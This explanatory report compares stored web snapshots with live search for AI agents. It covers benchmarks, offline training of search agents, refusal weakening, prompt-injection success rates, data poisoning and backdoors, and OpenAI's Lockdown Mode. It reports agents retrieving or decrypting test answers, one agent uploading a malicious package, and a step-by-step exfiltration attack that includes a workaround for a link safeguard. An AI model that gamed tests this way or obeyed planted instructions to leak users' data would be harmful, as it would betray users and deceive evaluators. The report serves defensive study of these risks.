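On the 57 surviving questions, the strongest agent scored 86.0% with the original small collection and 80.7% with ClimbMix, a difference of only three questions, though it made 63% more searches with ClimbMix. When given the supporting documents directly, it answered all 57 correctly. A capable agent can therefore mostly make up for a page being buried among half a billion others by searching more, but it can't retrieve a page that nobody stored.

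### Research reports from a 2022 snapshot

Many users want a long report that draws on many pages, so any single missing page matters less. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) compared five systems on 1,000 complex questions from the search logs of Microsoft's Bing. Each system answered the questions once with its usual commercial search service and once with a 2022 snapshot of popular web pages, which was then about three years old. A language model judged how many of the key points each answer covered.

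| System | Key points covered with live search | Key points covered with the 2022 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9% | 42.8% |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| Search-o1 (short answers) | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| Search-R1 (short answers) | 5.5% | 5.0% |

Four of the five covered more points with the old snapshot. But the scoring favours the snapshot, because the key points came from pages that Bing users had clicked on, and the snapshot contained those pages. A report would lose no marks for missing every development since 2022, and might lose some for replacing an old point with a newer finding.

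Other measures, which depend less on those pages, changed little, some rising and some falling. With the snapshot, GPT-Researcher's citations supported its claims slightly less well (85.4 against 89.1 out of 100), and its reports scored about three points lower for clarity and insight. OpenDeepSearch's citations were weaker too, but its clarity and insight scores rose slightly. The experiment is fairly good evidence that an old snapshot can support a readable, well-sourced report on a lasting subject, but it doesn't show whether the report is up to date.

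The forecasting tests in the previous section avoid this bias because their answers came from later events. Models also did better on those tests with an archive of old pages than without one.

### Actions that need a live site

Tests with stored collections usually let an agent search and read, so they don't measure what it loses by being unable to act at all. For example, an assistant with only stored pages can explain how to renew a passport and draft answers for the form, but it can't submit the form or learn whether the office accepted it.

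Some information is also available only on request. A railway site lists trains and fares after someone enters two stations and a date. A crawler that stores the site's ordinary pages won't enter every combination, and the fares may change within minutes. The same is true of a shop's current stock or a clinic's next free appointment. Hourly snapshots would help little with these requests, though the assistant can still save the user time by preparing everything up to the final step.

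### Agents that learn to search on stored pages

Developers also use stored pages to train search agents, which attempt thousands of questions and earn rewards for correct answers. The agents in *LiteResearcher* (2026) made 45.8 million searches and 27.4 million page requests during training, all on local copies. Commercial services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000 for the same searches and requests.

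The saving from training agents on stored pages would matter little if they did badly on the live web. ProMMSearchAgent compares two otherwise identical agents, one trained on stored Wikipedia and one on live Google results. Across five tests, the agent trained on Wikipedia averaged 48.8%, and the one trained on live results scored 1.88 points higher. Searches and other tool calls took 13 times as long in live training. Both agents had only one pass through the training questions, so the gap might change with longer training.

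Comparisons between agents from different teams are harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared agents with 7 billion parameters each. Three trained on stored or simulated pages averaged between 19% and 51%, while those trained on the live web averaged between 57% and 71%. The paper presents this as a sign that live training matters, but the agents also differed in their training questions and methods. In *SearchGym* (2026), an agent trained entirely offline in a simulated web beat ASearcher, one of the live-trained agents, by 3.89 points on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and by 17 points on another search test.

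Other offline-trained agents have done well on live search. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a 2022 snapshot. On live search it averaged 66.0% across seven sets of questions, matching or beating earlier systems of up to 7 billion parameters. *OffSeeker* (2026) reports that its small agent, trained offline on examples of better and worse answers, matched some models of up to 30 billion parameters that ran searches during training. Neither result isolates the effect of stored pages, but both would be surprising if training on them did serious harm.

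Gaps in the collection can do more damage than its age. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many researchers use for training lacked evidence needed for 3,321 of the study's 9,000 training questions. The model still answered 1,697 of those correctly at least once, presumably from memory or by guessing, and the training rewarded it as if its searches had worked. Agents trained on the incomplete copy scored 2 to 6 points lower than agents trained with the missing documents added. That gap was larger than the differences between the four training methods tested. When the researchers instead removed the unanswerable questions, the gap shrank to about a point or less.

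A search agent mainly has to learn how to search, for example how to word a query and when to try again. Those skills stay useful when facts change, such as who runs a company. So a developer can train an agent on old pages and connect it to new ones afterwards, provided the old pages contain the answers to the training questions.

### Repeatable results and hidden answers

A test on the live web can give a different result a month later even if the model hasn't changed, because web pages and search rankings change. With a fixed collection of pages, researchers can change one thing at a time and check whether a wrong answer came from a missing page, a poor search or bad reasoning.

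Companies that update a stored collection need a similar check. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) kept the model, prompt and search method the same while enlarging the collection. Because a model's answers can vary between attempts, the researchers asked each question twice at each collection size and compared that variation with the changes between sizes. Enlarging the collection changed more answers than repeating the question did, even when overall accuracy barely changed. For example, an assistant that gets 80 of 100 questions right both before and after an update may have corrected ten mistakes and made ten new ones, leaving customers who rely on the newly wrong answers worse off.

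Fixed sources also make it harder for a model to look up the answers to a test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) examined three search agents from Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, each agent retrieved a copy of the test with its answers for about 3.4% of the questions. The copies were on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. In one case, an agent compared its own answer with the posted one and chose the posted one.

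When the team blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. This lowers the score on the whole test by at most half a percentage point, which matters only when two models have nearly equal scores. But the team looked only for Hugging Face addresses that contained the test's name, so it did not count answers on blogs or in research papers.

Han and colleagues also set Perplexity's date filter to the day before each test's release. On Humanity's Last Exam and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the agents still did much better than without search, though not as well as with unrestricted search. Older pages seem to have provided much of the benefit of search, although the filter may also have let some later pages through. Some of the newer pages were copies or discussions of the test, so the remaining gap isn't purely a loss in usefulness. Scores on GPQA,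 a test of graduate-level science, hardly changed under any of the restrictions, including a ban on all searching.

More capable agents can get past stronger protection, such as encryption. The publishers of the BrowseComp test encrypted its answers, but Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus found the test's code online, rebuilt the decryption method and recovered the answers from another copy of the data. Limiting the agent to a snapshot made before the test was published would prevent this, while blocking one website wouldn't reliably do so, because the snapshot would contain neither the code nor the answers.

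A later snapshot may include the test answers, so Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues now exclude any question that appears with its answer in a single stored document. They also found that some answers in older tests were out of date. An agent with live search could give the correct current answer and be marked wrong, so a test with fixed answers needs sources from about the same time as those answers.

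### Which tasks lose little and which lose most

Explanations of settled subjects and most answers about history or basic science lose little when sources are old, particularly when a capable model can supply much of the answer from its training. Answers about current events lose most of their accuracy if the stored copy predates the event. Questions about obscure facts are risky however recent the copy is, because the necessary page may never have been stored. Bookings, payments and live prices require access to the site itself.

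The figures above come mainly from news, general knowledge and research questions, so they don't carry over directly to software or medicine. In those fields, a source's age can matter much more for one question than for another on the same subject. A programmer maintaining an old program needs the documentation for the version of the library it uses. The current documentation may describe functions that this version lacks, so a frozen copy from the right year is the better source. For a new project, the current documentation is usually better. Someone about to install a package may need a security warning from the past few hours, as in the agent-framework attack.

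In medicine, an average score can hide the most serious errors. The anatomy in a ten-year-old textbook is still almost entirely right, and an assistant that relied on the book might do well on a general exam. But if regulators have since lowered a drug's maximum dose, one outdated answer could injure a patient. Whoever maintains the assistant's sources has to add the new guidance and also remove the old guidance or mark it clearly as superseded, because models can follow an outdated passage even when they are also given the current one.

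## Tests of harmful content in live and stored web pages

Storing web pages may protect against harmful content, because people can inspect a copy before a model reads it and the text stays the same afterwards. How much this helps depends on why a page is harmful. Some pages cause harm unintentionally, as when outdated advice from a medical textbook leads to a patient's injury. Others are written to mislead AI systems, and some weaken a model's refusals even though they are accurate and well meant.

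### Pages that make models less likely to refuse

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as writing a bomb threat. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested whether reading a web page weakens these refusals. They took 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench test and matched them with 1,405 real, unaltered pages on the same subjects. Some pages contained safety warnings or arguments against the request, while others contained the requested material.

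The researchers tested eight openly available models with roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Granite and Phi families. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

| Condition | What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The harmful request alone | 1.80 |
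| Pasted page | The text of the page and the request in one message | 2.47 |
| Fetched page | An address and the request in one message; the model fetched the page, then answered | 2.66 |
| Delayed request | An address first, and the request only after the model had fetched the page | 2.44 |

If a score of 3 or more counts as compliance, the models complied with 28.7% of requests without a web page and 47.1% after fetching one.

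Even pages that opposed the request raised the average to 2.25, and the increase was statistically clear in five of the eight models. Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote one after reading an emergency plan for buildings that receive bomb threats. The plan contained no sample threat. In such responses from two Qwen models, Nawal and colleagues found that nearly 90% of the three-word sequences didn't appear in the page. They think the page brings up the subject and the model supplies the harmful details from its training.

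They tested this explanation by replacing the dangerous terms in the warning pages with neutral ones and leaving the warnings in place. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the original pages had cut the probability of opening a response with typical refusal words from 83% to 18%. Replacing the terms raised it to 65%.

Nawal and colleagues had saved all of these pages beforehand so that every condition used the same text. A frozen copy of the web can therefore produce the whole effect. The effect depended on the page's relevance: when the model fetched a page on an unrelated subject, the average score was 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. The researchers didn't compare saved pages with live ones, so they can't rule out some extra danger from live pages. But a model has no obvious reason to respond differently to identical text because of where the text was stored.

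*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models on harmful requests with no retrieval, with Wikipedia only, and with the open web. On one of the two sets of requests, the models refused 97% on average without retrieval, 80% with Wikipedia, and 78% when the same agent software searched the web. This is only a partial test of live against stored pages, because Wikipedia is also a live site and the comparison is between a narrow source and a broad one. Nearly all of the drop in refusals appeared with Wikipedia alone, even though it is well moderated.

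The effect may be much smaller in current commercial models. Nawal and colleagues tested six older ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude by less than 0.1, but those of two Gemini models by about 0.4 and 0.6. These figures exclude requests for copyrighted text, which four of the six models complied with much less after reading a page.

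The proposed defence, DEFER, is the delayed request in the table. A model that has fetched a page in response to a harmful request has already begun to comply, and the researchers found that this makes it less likely to refuse. Giving the model the request only after it had fetched the page removed about a quarter of the increase in harmfulness, which left the score almost the same as when the researchers pasted the page into the prompt. DEFER did not appear to reduce usefulness, since average accuracy on a small set of trivia questions rose from 68.5% to 85.0%. It suits an assistant that receives a link from the user, but not an agent that does its own searching, which needs the request to decide what to search for.

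Screening the stored pages would help little. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged only 39% of the pages that supplied what a harmful request asked for and 19% of those that opposed it. Leaving the opposing pages unflagged is reasonable, because a document such as an emergency plan is legitimate. The same classifier flagged 97% of the harmful requests when they were presented without a page. As a filter on the models' answers, it cut compliance after fetching a page to 5.1%, compared with 3.6% without one, but its false-alarm rate was 21% to 25%. Checking requests and answers is therefore more promising than screening the stored pages.

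### How often planted instructions work

An attacker can use a stored page for prompt injection as well as a live one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers prepared each scenario in advance, including the agent's earlier steps, and left a gap in an email, file or web page for the attacker's text. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its final reply. Every model failed on some attempts, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the conversation they were trying to hijack, which real attackers usually can't.

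Later tests cover newer models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. *INFUSE* (2026) attacks agents through many kinds of material they read. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) plants text that alters part of the agent's task, and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) plants text in the documents a model uses to write compliance paperwork.

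| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | *INFUSE* | 12.6% |
| GLM-5 | *Beyond Instruction Override* | 12.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | *Beyond Instruction Override* | 17.4% |

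The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the tests use different attacks and define success differently. They show that the danger remains, even though the best results have become very good. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. However, newer models aren't always safer. In *INFUSE*, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5, compared with 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano.

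An average can also hide a weakness to one type of attack. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Claude Sonnet 5 almost never obeyed text telling it to ignore its instructions or leak data. The average success rate of attacks on it was still 10.7%, so some other type must have worked far more often. Text meant to make a model falsify information worked on the older GPT-4o in every trial.

Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports that in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the share that had succeeded at least once was 78.6%. If every attempt had been equally and independently likely to succeed, that share would have reached about 98% by the 20th (1 − 0.822²⁰), so some targets must have been much harder than others. In a restricted programming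 environment, all 200 attempts failed.

### What storing a page blocks and what it preserves

A live site can show an AI agent a different page from the one people see, or generate one for a particular visitor. It can also respond to what the agent does, and its owner can revise a failed attack and try again. A stored copy prevents all of this because the attacker has to choose the text in advance. Reading the copy also sends nothing to the original site, which removes one way to exfiltrate data.

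A stored copy of a web page preserves any planted text that was there when the provider collected the page. A site that recognises the provider's crawler can also give it a special version, which the provider then serves to everyone.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 collection, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for planted instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Many were pranks, attempts to improve a site's reputation or efforts to keep AI systems away, such as an instruction to return random numbers. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that Google's researchers also found mostly pranks and experiments in Common Crawl, but that malicious cases rose by 32% between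 November 2025 and February 2026.

Using an older copy of a page doesn't avoid most planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier versions of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the versions from three months earlier, 93% already contained planted instructions, as did 77% of those from six months earlier and 66% of those from a year earlier. These figures exclude pages whose owners had removed the instructions before October 2025. Using an older copy of those pages would bring the instructions back.

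A stored copy can also be worse than the current page. When the researchers visited the live pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions placed in ordinary page elements were gone, for example because a job listing had closed. An assistant reading the October copy would still encounter those instructions.

The format of the copy also affects how often models obey planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 affected pages in several formats. The models obeyed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 1.1% with a structured version that preserved clues about what a visitor could see. Stripping a page to plain text makes hidden instructions look like ordinary writing. But it also removes the technical headers that a site sends with each page, which contained nearly half of the instructions in Common Crawl.

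The main advantage of a stored collection is that its owner can search it for planted text before any model reads it, but the matches need careful checking. More than half of the 27,860 suspicious phrases that the researchers found in Common Crawl were harmless. Many of Google's matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. A filter that deleted every match would remove much of what a security team might want to read, and it would still miss attacks with unfamiliar wording.

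### How a snapshot can be corrupted

An attacker who knows when someone will copy a web page can tamper with it just beforehand. Wikipedia, for example, publishes a complete copy of its English edition twice a month, and many training datasets include one. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but any vandalism present when an article is copied stays in that copy permanently.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that outsiders could predict, to within about half an hour, when most Wikipedia articles would be copied into a stored snapshot. About a third of the malicious edits in their records lasted more than an hour, so a well-timed one had a fair chance of being copied. They estimated that an attacker could have corrupted 6.5% of English articles this way, and up to 25% in one other language they checked. They worked from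 past records and made no edits themselves. Bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep an attacker far below those shares.

But an attacker may need far less than 6.5%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a few corrupted documents. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 corrupted documents, but 250 were enough for every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

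The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the effect was no weaker. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so 250 articles would be about 0.004% of them.

The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless result, because it is easy to measure. In a separate experiment, they further trained finished models on data that included corrupted examples, which created a backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of corrupted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Another backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, so they don't establish how many corrupted documents it would take to create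 a backdoor in a much larger model.

Corrupting a collection that a model searches can be even easier than corrupting its training data. The false text doesn't have to change what the model learned, so one page can be enough if the search returns it for the right question.

### What a fingerprint can guarantee

Some supposed snapshots, such as the LAION-400M collection of images and captions, are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents again. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M images, but they found no sign that anyone had attacked the collection this way.

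The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint, and if the hash is secure, nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. If the list's publisher includes a fingerprint for each file, users can discard any download that doesn't match.

A matching fingerprint guarantees only that the file is the same one the publisher fingerprinted, and that file may already have been unsafe. A Wikipedia copy that contained a malicious edit when it was fingerprinted would still match. So would agent-framework 1.26.1, if someone calculated its fingerprint from the file that the attacker had uploaded. The user also has to trust the source of the fingerprint, because if an attacker can replace both the file and its fingerprint, the new file will pass the check.

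Fingerprint checks also reject files with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues checked a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Many sites had presumably resized or compressed their pictures. A looser fingerprint could tolerate such changes, but an attacker could design an image to fool it. Keeping the files themselves avoids this problem, if the owner has the storage space and the legal right to keep them.

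### Waiting before copying

Waiting can help with the problem that fingerprints leave open. A minimum-age rule, such as the seven-day wait that CISA recommended after the Axios attack, admits an item to a collection only after it has been public for a set period. Even a one-day rule keeps out a malicious package that its host removes within an hour, whether a criminal uploaded it or an AI model did, as Claude Mythos 5 did during a security test in 2026. However, a one-day rule also delays urgent security fixes by a day.

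A one-day wait would have been enough to avoid both bad versions of agent-framework and the first bad version of Axios, since each was available for less than three hours. CISA's seven-day wait would have added no protection in these cases. It would help against attacks that take several days to discover, but we can't tell how common those are from three cases that were discovered quickly.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding back an English Wikipedia article for five minutes would give editors time to undo half of the malicious changes, and holding it for a day would give them time to undo 90%. Extending the wait to a week could therefore catch at most another 10%. The longer wait may help more with software, because password thieves have more reason than vandals to hide their changes. The benefit also depends on somebody examining new releases early. If every customer waited a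 week, mostly security companies and automatic scanners would be left to find the problems.

Waiting to install security fixes can leave websites open to attack. PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, received emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). A one-day waiting rule would have delayed the fixes until 22 October, and a seven-day rule until 28 October. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). A website with a strict seven-day rule would have remained exposed for at least two days after attackers had a working method.

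An organisation can let urgent fixes skip the wait, but it shouldn't rely on a release's own description, because an attacker can label a malicious version as a security fix. Carlini and colleagues proposed a similar exception for Wikipedia. Its curators would freeze a copy, hold it for a while and then apply only the corrections trusted moderators had made in the meantime. For software, someone independent of the package's publisher could confirm the flaw is real and inspect the fix before approving it.

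A company can install only packages that are at least a week old and still let its assistant read each day's security bulletins. On 20 November, such an assistant could have warned the programmer about the bad versions of agent-framework while they were still too new to install.

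## Products that search stored copies instead of the live web

An assistant that reads daily security bulletins needs current pages, which most assistants get through live search. Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI's researchers discussed the risks of giving a model web access. The company now offers several settings that use stored pages instead of live ones, mainly to make it harder for attackers to steal users' data.

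### From WebGPT to live search

WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model that could look things up using a text-only browser (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). It could send a query to Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, search within a page, scroll, and quote a passage as a reference. Human judges preferred the best version's answers 56% of the time when comparing them with answers from the people who had demonstrated the task.

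The researchers worried most about what the model might do with live access. If it could fill in web forms, for example, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. If the model discovered this on its own while being rewarded for answers people liked, training would probably strengthen the habit, so the danger exists before release as well as after.

Nakano and colleagues considered this risk very low for WebGPT, which could only send Bing queries and follow existing links and was far too weak to escape those limits. They thought developers of more capable models should face a heavier burden of proof before giving them web access, even in training.

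The WebGPT paper's discussion of live access doesn't cover planted text. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to AI agents, notes that WebGPT didn't clean up the pages it read and had no defence against attempts to redirect it. That mattered little in 2021, because WebGPT mostly answered general questions from a Reddit forum and had no private files to steal.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without web access, and its training text mostly ended in 2021. The company added browsing for paying subscribers in 2023 and built-in search in 2024. People also began to upload confidential files and connect their email and company records. A single conversation could then contain both private documents and web pages written by strangers, which made text planted in those pages to manipulate the model much more dangerous.

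### How a theft works, step by step

Suppose a lawyer uploads a confidential draft of a takeover agreement to ChatGPT and asks how the price compares with recent deals in the industry. An attacker has published a page about such deals. With live browsing, a theft could go like this:

1. ChatGPT opens the attacker's page and reads the planted text, which tells it to fetch more figures from a certain address and to add the buyer's name and the offer price to the end.
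2. The model follows the instruction and writes out the address, including the private details.
3. The browsing tool sends a request for that address.
4. The attacker's server receives the request and records it. It doesn't matter what the server sends back, because the attacker now has the price.

OpenAI's safeguard for links would probably stop this version, because no independent crawler would have seen an address with that price in it. In principle, an attacker could get around the safeguard by creating a public page for each letter and digit. The attacker would use the planted text to direct the model to open the pages in an order that spells out the price. No single address would reveal the price, but the attacker could read it from the order of requests in the server's log.

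Cached search blocks both versions at step 3. The browsing tool looks for the page in OpenAI's own store, and no live requests leave the company's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT gets either a stored copy or no page, and the attacker's server receives nothing in both cases.

Steps 1 and 2 can still happen. OpenAI's crawler may have stored the attacker's page with the planted text, or the lawyer may upload a file containing similar text. The instructions in that text could then make ChatGPT misreport the comparable prices, which someone on the other side of the deal might find as useful as knowing the offer.

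### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that limits browsing to stored copies of web pages and blocks several other ways data could leave. OpenAI announced it on 13 February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. The company intended it for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most people do not need it. On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

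OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page lists the restrictions.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored pages only | Search, with results that may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web | Uploading and generating images |
| Deep research, which writes long reports from many pages | Off | Ordinary search of stored pages |
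| Agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites | Off | Advice on how to do the task |
| Canvas, a workspace for documents and code | Code written there can't use the network | Work that needs no connection |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse | Files the user uploads |

Images are on the list because an image's address can carry private data, as a page's address can. Deep research is a more surprising loss, since Ning and colleagues found that research systems could write well-sourced reports from a three-year-old snapshot. OpenAI's general explanation is that it turns a feature off completely when it can't give strong deterministic guarantees of data safety, meaning protections that work the same way every time, whatever the model has read.

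The mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, the option to share conversations, or whether OpenAI may use a conversation for training. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex, so a programmer who turns it on in ChatGPT and then gives Codex an open connection has protected only ChatGPT.

### Apps and other remaining ways out

ChatGPT can also connect to apps, which are outside services such as email or a project tracker. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access and changes to these services when either would conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, so administrators must decide which to allow.

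OpenAI advises administrators to avoid untrusted apps. Even a search within such an app can give private data to whoever runs it. The company also warns against letting ChatGPT write to a trusted app if outsiders might see what it writes. The lawyer's firm, for instance, might let ChatGPT post comments in a tracker that clients can read. Planted text could make it post the offer price there, where an attacker with a client's login could read it. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, but it can give ChatGPT a secret that then leaks by another route.

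Attackers have a reason to target such connections because they can be used to take over AI agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that security researchers hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft through GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic tasks on software projects. All three companies paid the researchers rewards but published no security advisories.

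OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode will prevent theft. In its words, "Risk may remain through enabled Apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities, or newly discovered techniques."

Memory may be one such combination. Personal users can turn the mode off for a single chat, and the mode doesn't restrict what ChatGPT remembers. If ChatGPT remembered the offer price from a protected chat, the lawyer could later ask for deep research in an unprotected one and expose the price to live web pages. Planted instructions might carry over in the same way. Codex has a setting that addresses part of this problem. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, it can keep conversations that used web search or other outside material from becoming memories. The setting is off by default, but so is Codex's memory feature.

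Data could also leak through the user. A model that can't open the attacker's address can still put it in an answer as a link, and the lawyer might click it. The restrictions OpenAI lists cover what ChatGPT fetches, so they would not stop a request from the lawyer's browser.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, explains the logic of Lockdown Mode with what he calls the "lethal trifecta". Data theft by prompt injection is possible when an AI system has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and has some way to send data to the attacker. In the lawyer's chat, these are the agreement, the attacker's page and the browser. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

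Removing the agreement would make the chat useless to the lawyer. Removing untrusted content is hard because even a stored page may contain planted text that nobody has noticed. Willison therefore considers the system's ability to send data out by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful.

OpenAI advises developers who build their own products to search the public web and look up private records in separate requests. A hostile page can then reach only the web request, which contains no private data to leak. This works only if the developer is careful about what passes between the two requests. Web text passed to the private request may contain planted instructions, so that request must have no web access and no other way to send data out.

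Willison approves of Lockdown Mode because it doesn't rely on an AI system to recognise an attack. Even the most resistant models follow some planted instructions, but no instruction can make a model use a connection it doesn't have. Codex has a weaker safeguard, in which a second model can approve or reject requests for network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that this reviewer checks for data theft, among other dangers, but a clever enough attack might fool it too.

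Willison also infers from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against someone determined to steal data. An optional extra layer doesn't prove this by itself, since the default product already has safeguards such as the one for links. But OpenAI's announcement supports the inference fairly well. In it, the company concedes that some network features carry risks that the industry's protections don't yet fully address. OpenAI now labels those features "Elevated Risk" and plans to remove the label from each one once the protections are good enough for general use.

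People disagree about who should use Lockdown Mode despite the losses. The Next Web recommends it for anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT, while Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, recommends it more narrowly for people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. How much a user loses also depends on the task. The lawyer could compare past deals from stored pages with little trouble, but a journalist with confidential sources who is covering a breaking story would lose much more.

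OpenAI's documents on Lockdown Mode are good evidence of what the company designed and intended, but they include no test results or usage figures. Willison and The Next Web assess the design but don't report tests of it. An outside researcher could test the central claim by putting a made-up secret in a chat and planting instructions in a page that ChatGPT can find in its store. The instructions would tell ChatGPT to send the secret to the researcher's server. The researcher would also have to run the attack with the mode off, because a failed attack with the mode on is evidence of protection only if the same attack succeeds without it.

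### Offline web search for workspaces

OpenAI offers offline web search, which uses stored pages, separately from the rest of Lockdown Mode. It is available to certain business, education, healthcare and government workspaces, and some regulated workspaces have it by default. It covers only web search, so most other ChatGPT features work as before, including any that could send data out.

The setting is mainly meant to keep search queries from outside search companies. A query can reveal a secret even if no attacker is involved. For example, a search company that received the lawyer's question about two named companies would have a strong hint that one might buy the other. Offline search keeps such queries within OpenAI's systems, though OpenAI says this depends on how the workspace is set up.

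According to OpenAI, a stored copy of a page may be missing or old because the site blocks crawlers, requires a login, or builds its pages with scripts that a crawler can't easily run. The page may also be new, rarely visited, or hard to reach from the site's main pages. OpenAI recommends offline search for general research on stable subjects and suggests alternatives for other tasks.

| Task | Difficulty with stored pages | What OpenAI suggests |
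|---|---|---|
| Following recent events | The copy may be older than the live page | Live search, if allowed, or a current document from the user |
| Reading one particular address | The store may have no copy | Uploading the document or pasting its text |
| Proving what a page said at a certain time | The result may not show when OpenAI stored it | An official document or archived record |
| Researching small, specialised sites | Pages may be missing, old or incomplete | Checking other sources or uploading the material |
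| Using personalised or frequently changing pages | Much of the content may be absent | Exported files or an approved connection |

A user can upload a page that is missing from the stored copies and keep most of the protection against data theft. The user's browser fetches the page without sending the confidential conversation, and ChatGPT still can't contact the site. But the page may contain planted text that OpenAI has had no chance to screen.

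Users may not know the setting is on, because there may be no separate indicator. OpenAI suggests they might notice that some addresses don't load or that some results are out of date. Those are poor warning signs for someone who needs to know about a recent change.

The pages stored for offline search have different dates, so a forecasting researcher can't use them in place of a dated snapshot to recreate what people knew on 16 November. For the same reason, offline search won't reliably keep a model from learning today's date.

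### Codex's search modes

Codex has a setting for using stored or live pages, with three long-standing values: disabled, cached and live. OpenAI's *Config basics* gives cached as the default. Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search*, a post on a blog about Codex, describes a fourth value, indexed, which arrived with version 0.142 on 22 June 2026. The post cites OpenAI's changelog and the code that added the mode. OpenAI's configuration pages from early June list only the other three values, which is consistent with the later release.

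| Mode | Search results | Pages Codex can open through search | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | None | None | When the customer chooses it |
| Cached | From OpenAI's stored index | No live pages | By default |
| Indexed | Current, from a live search | Only addresses that OpenAI's server approves | When the customer chooses it |
| Live | Current, from a live search | Live pages on the open web | When the customer chooses it, or by default with full access |

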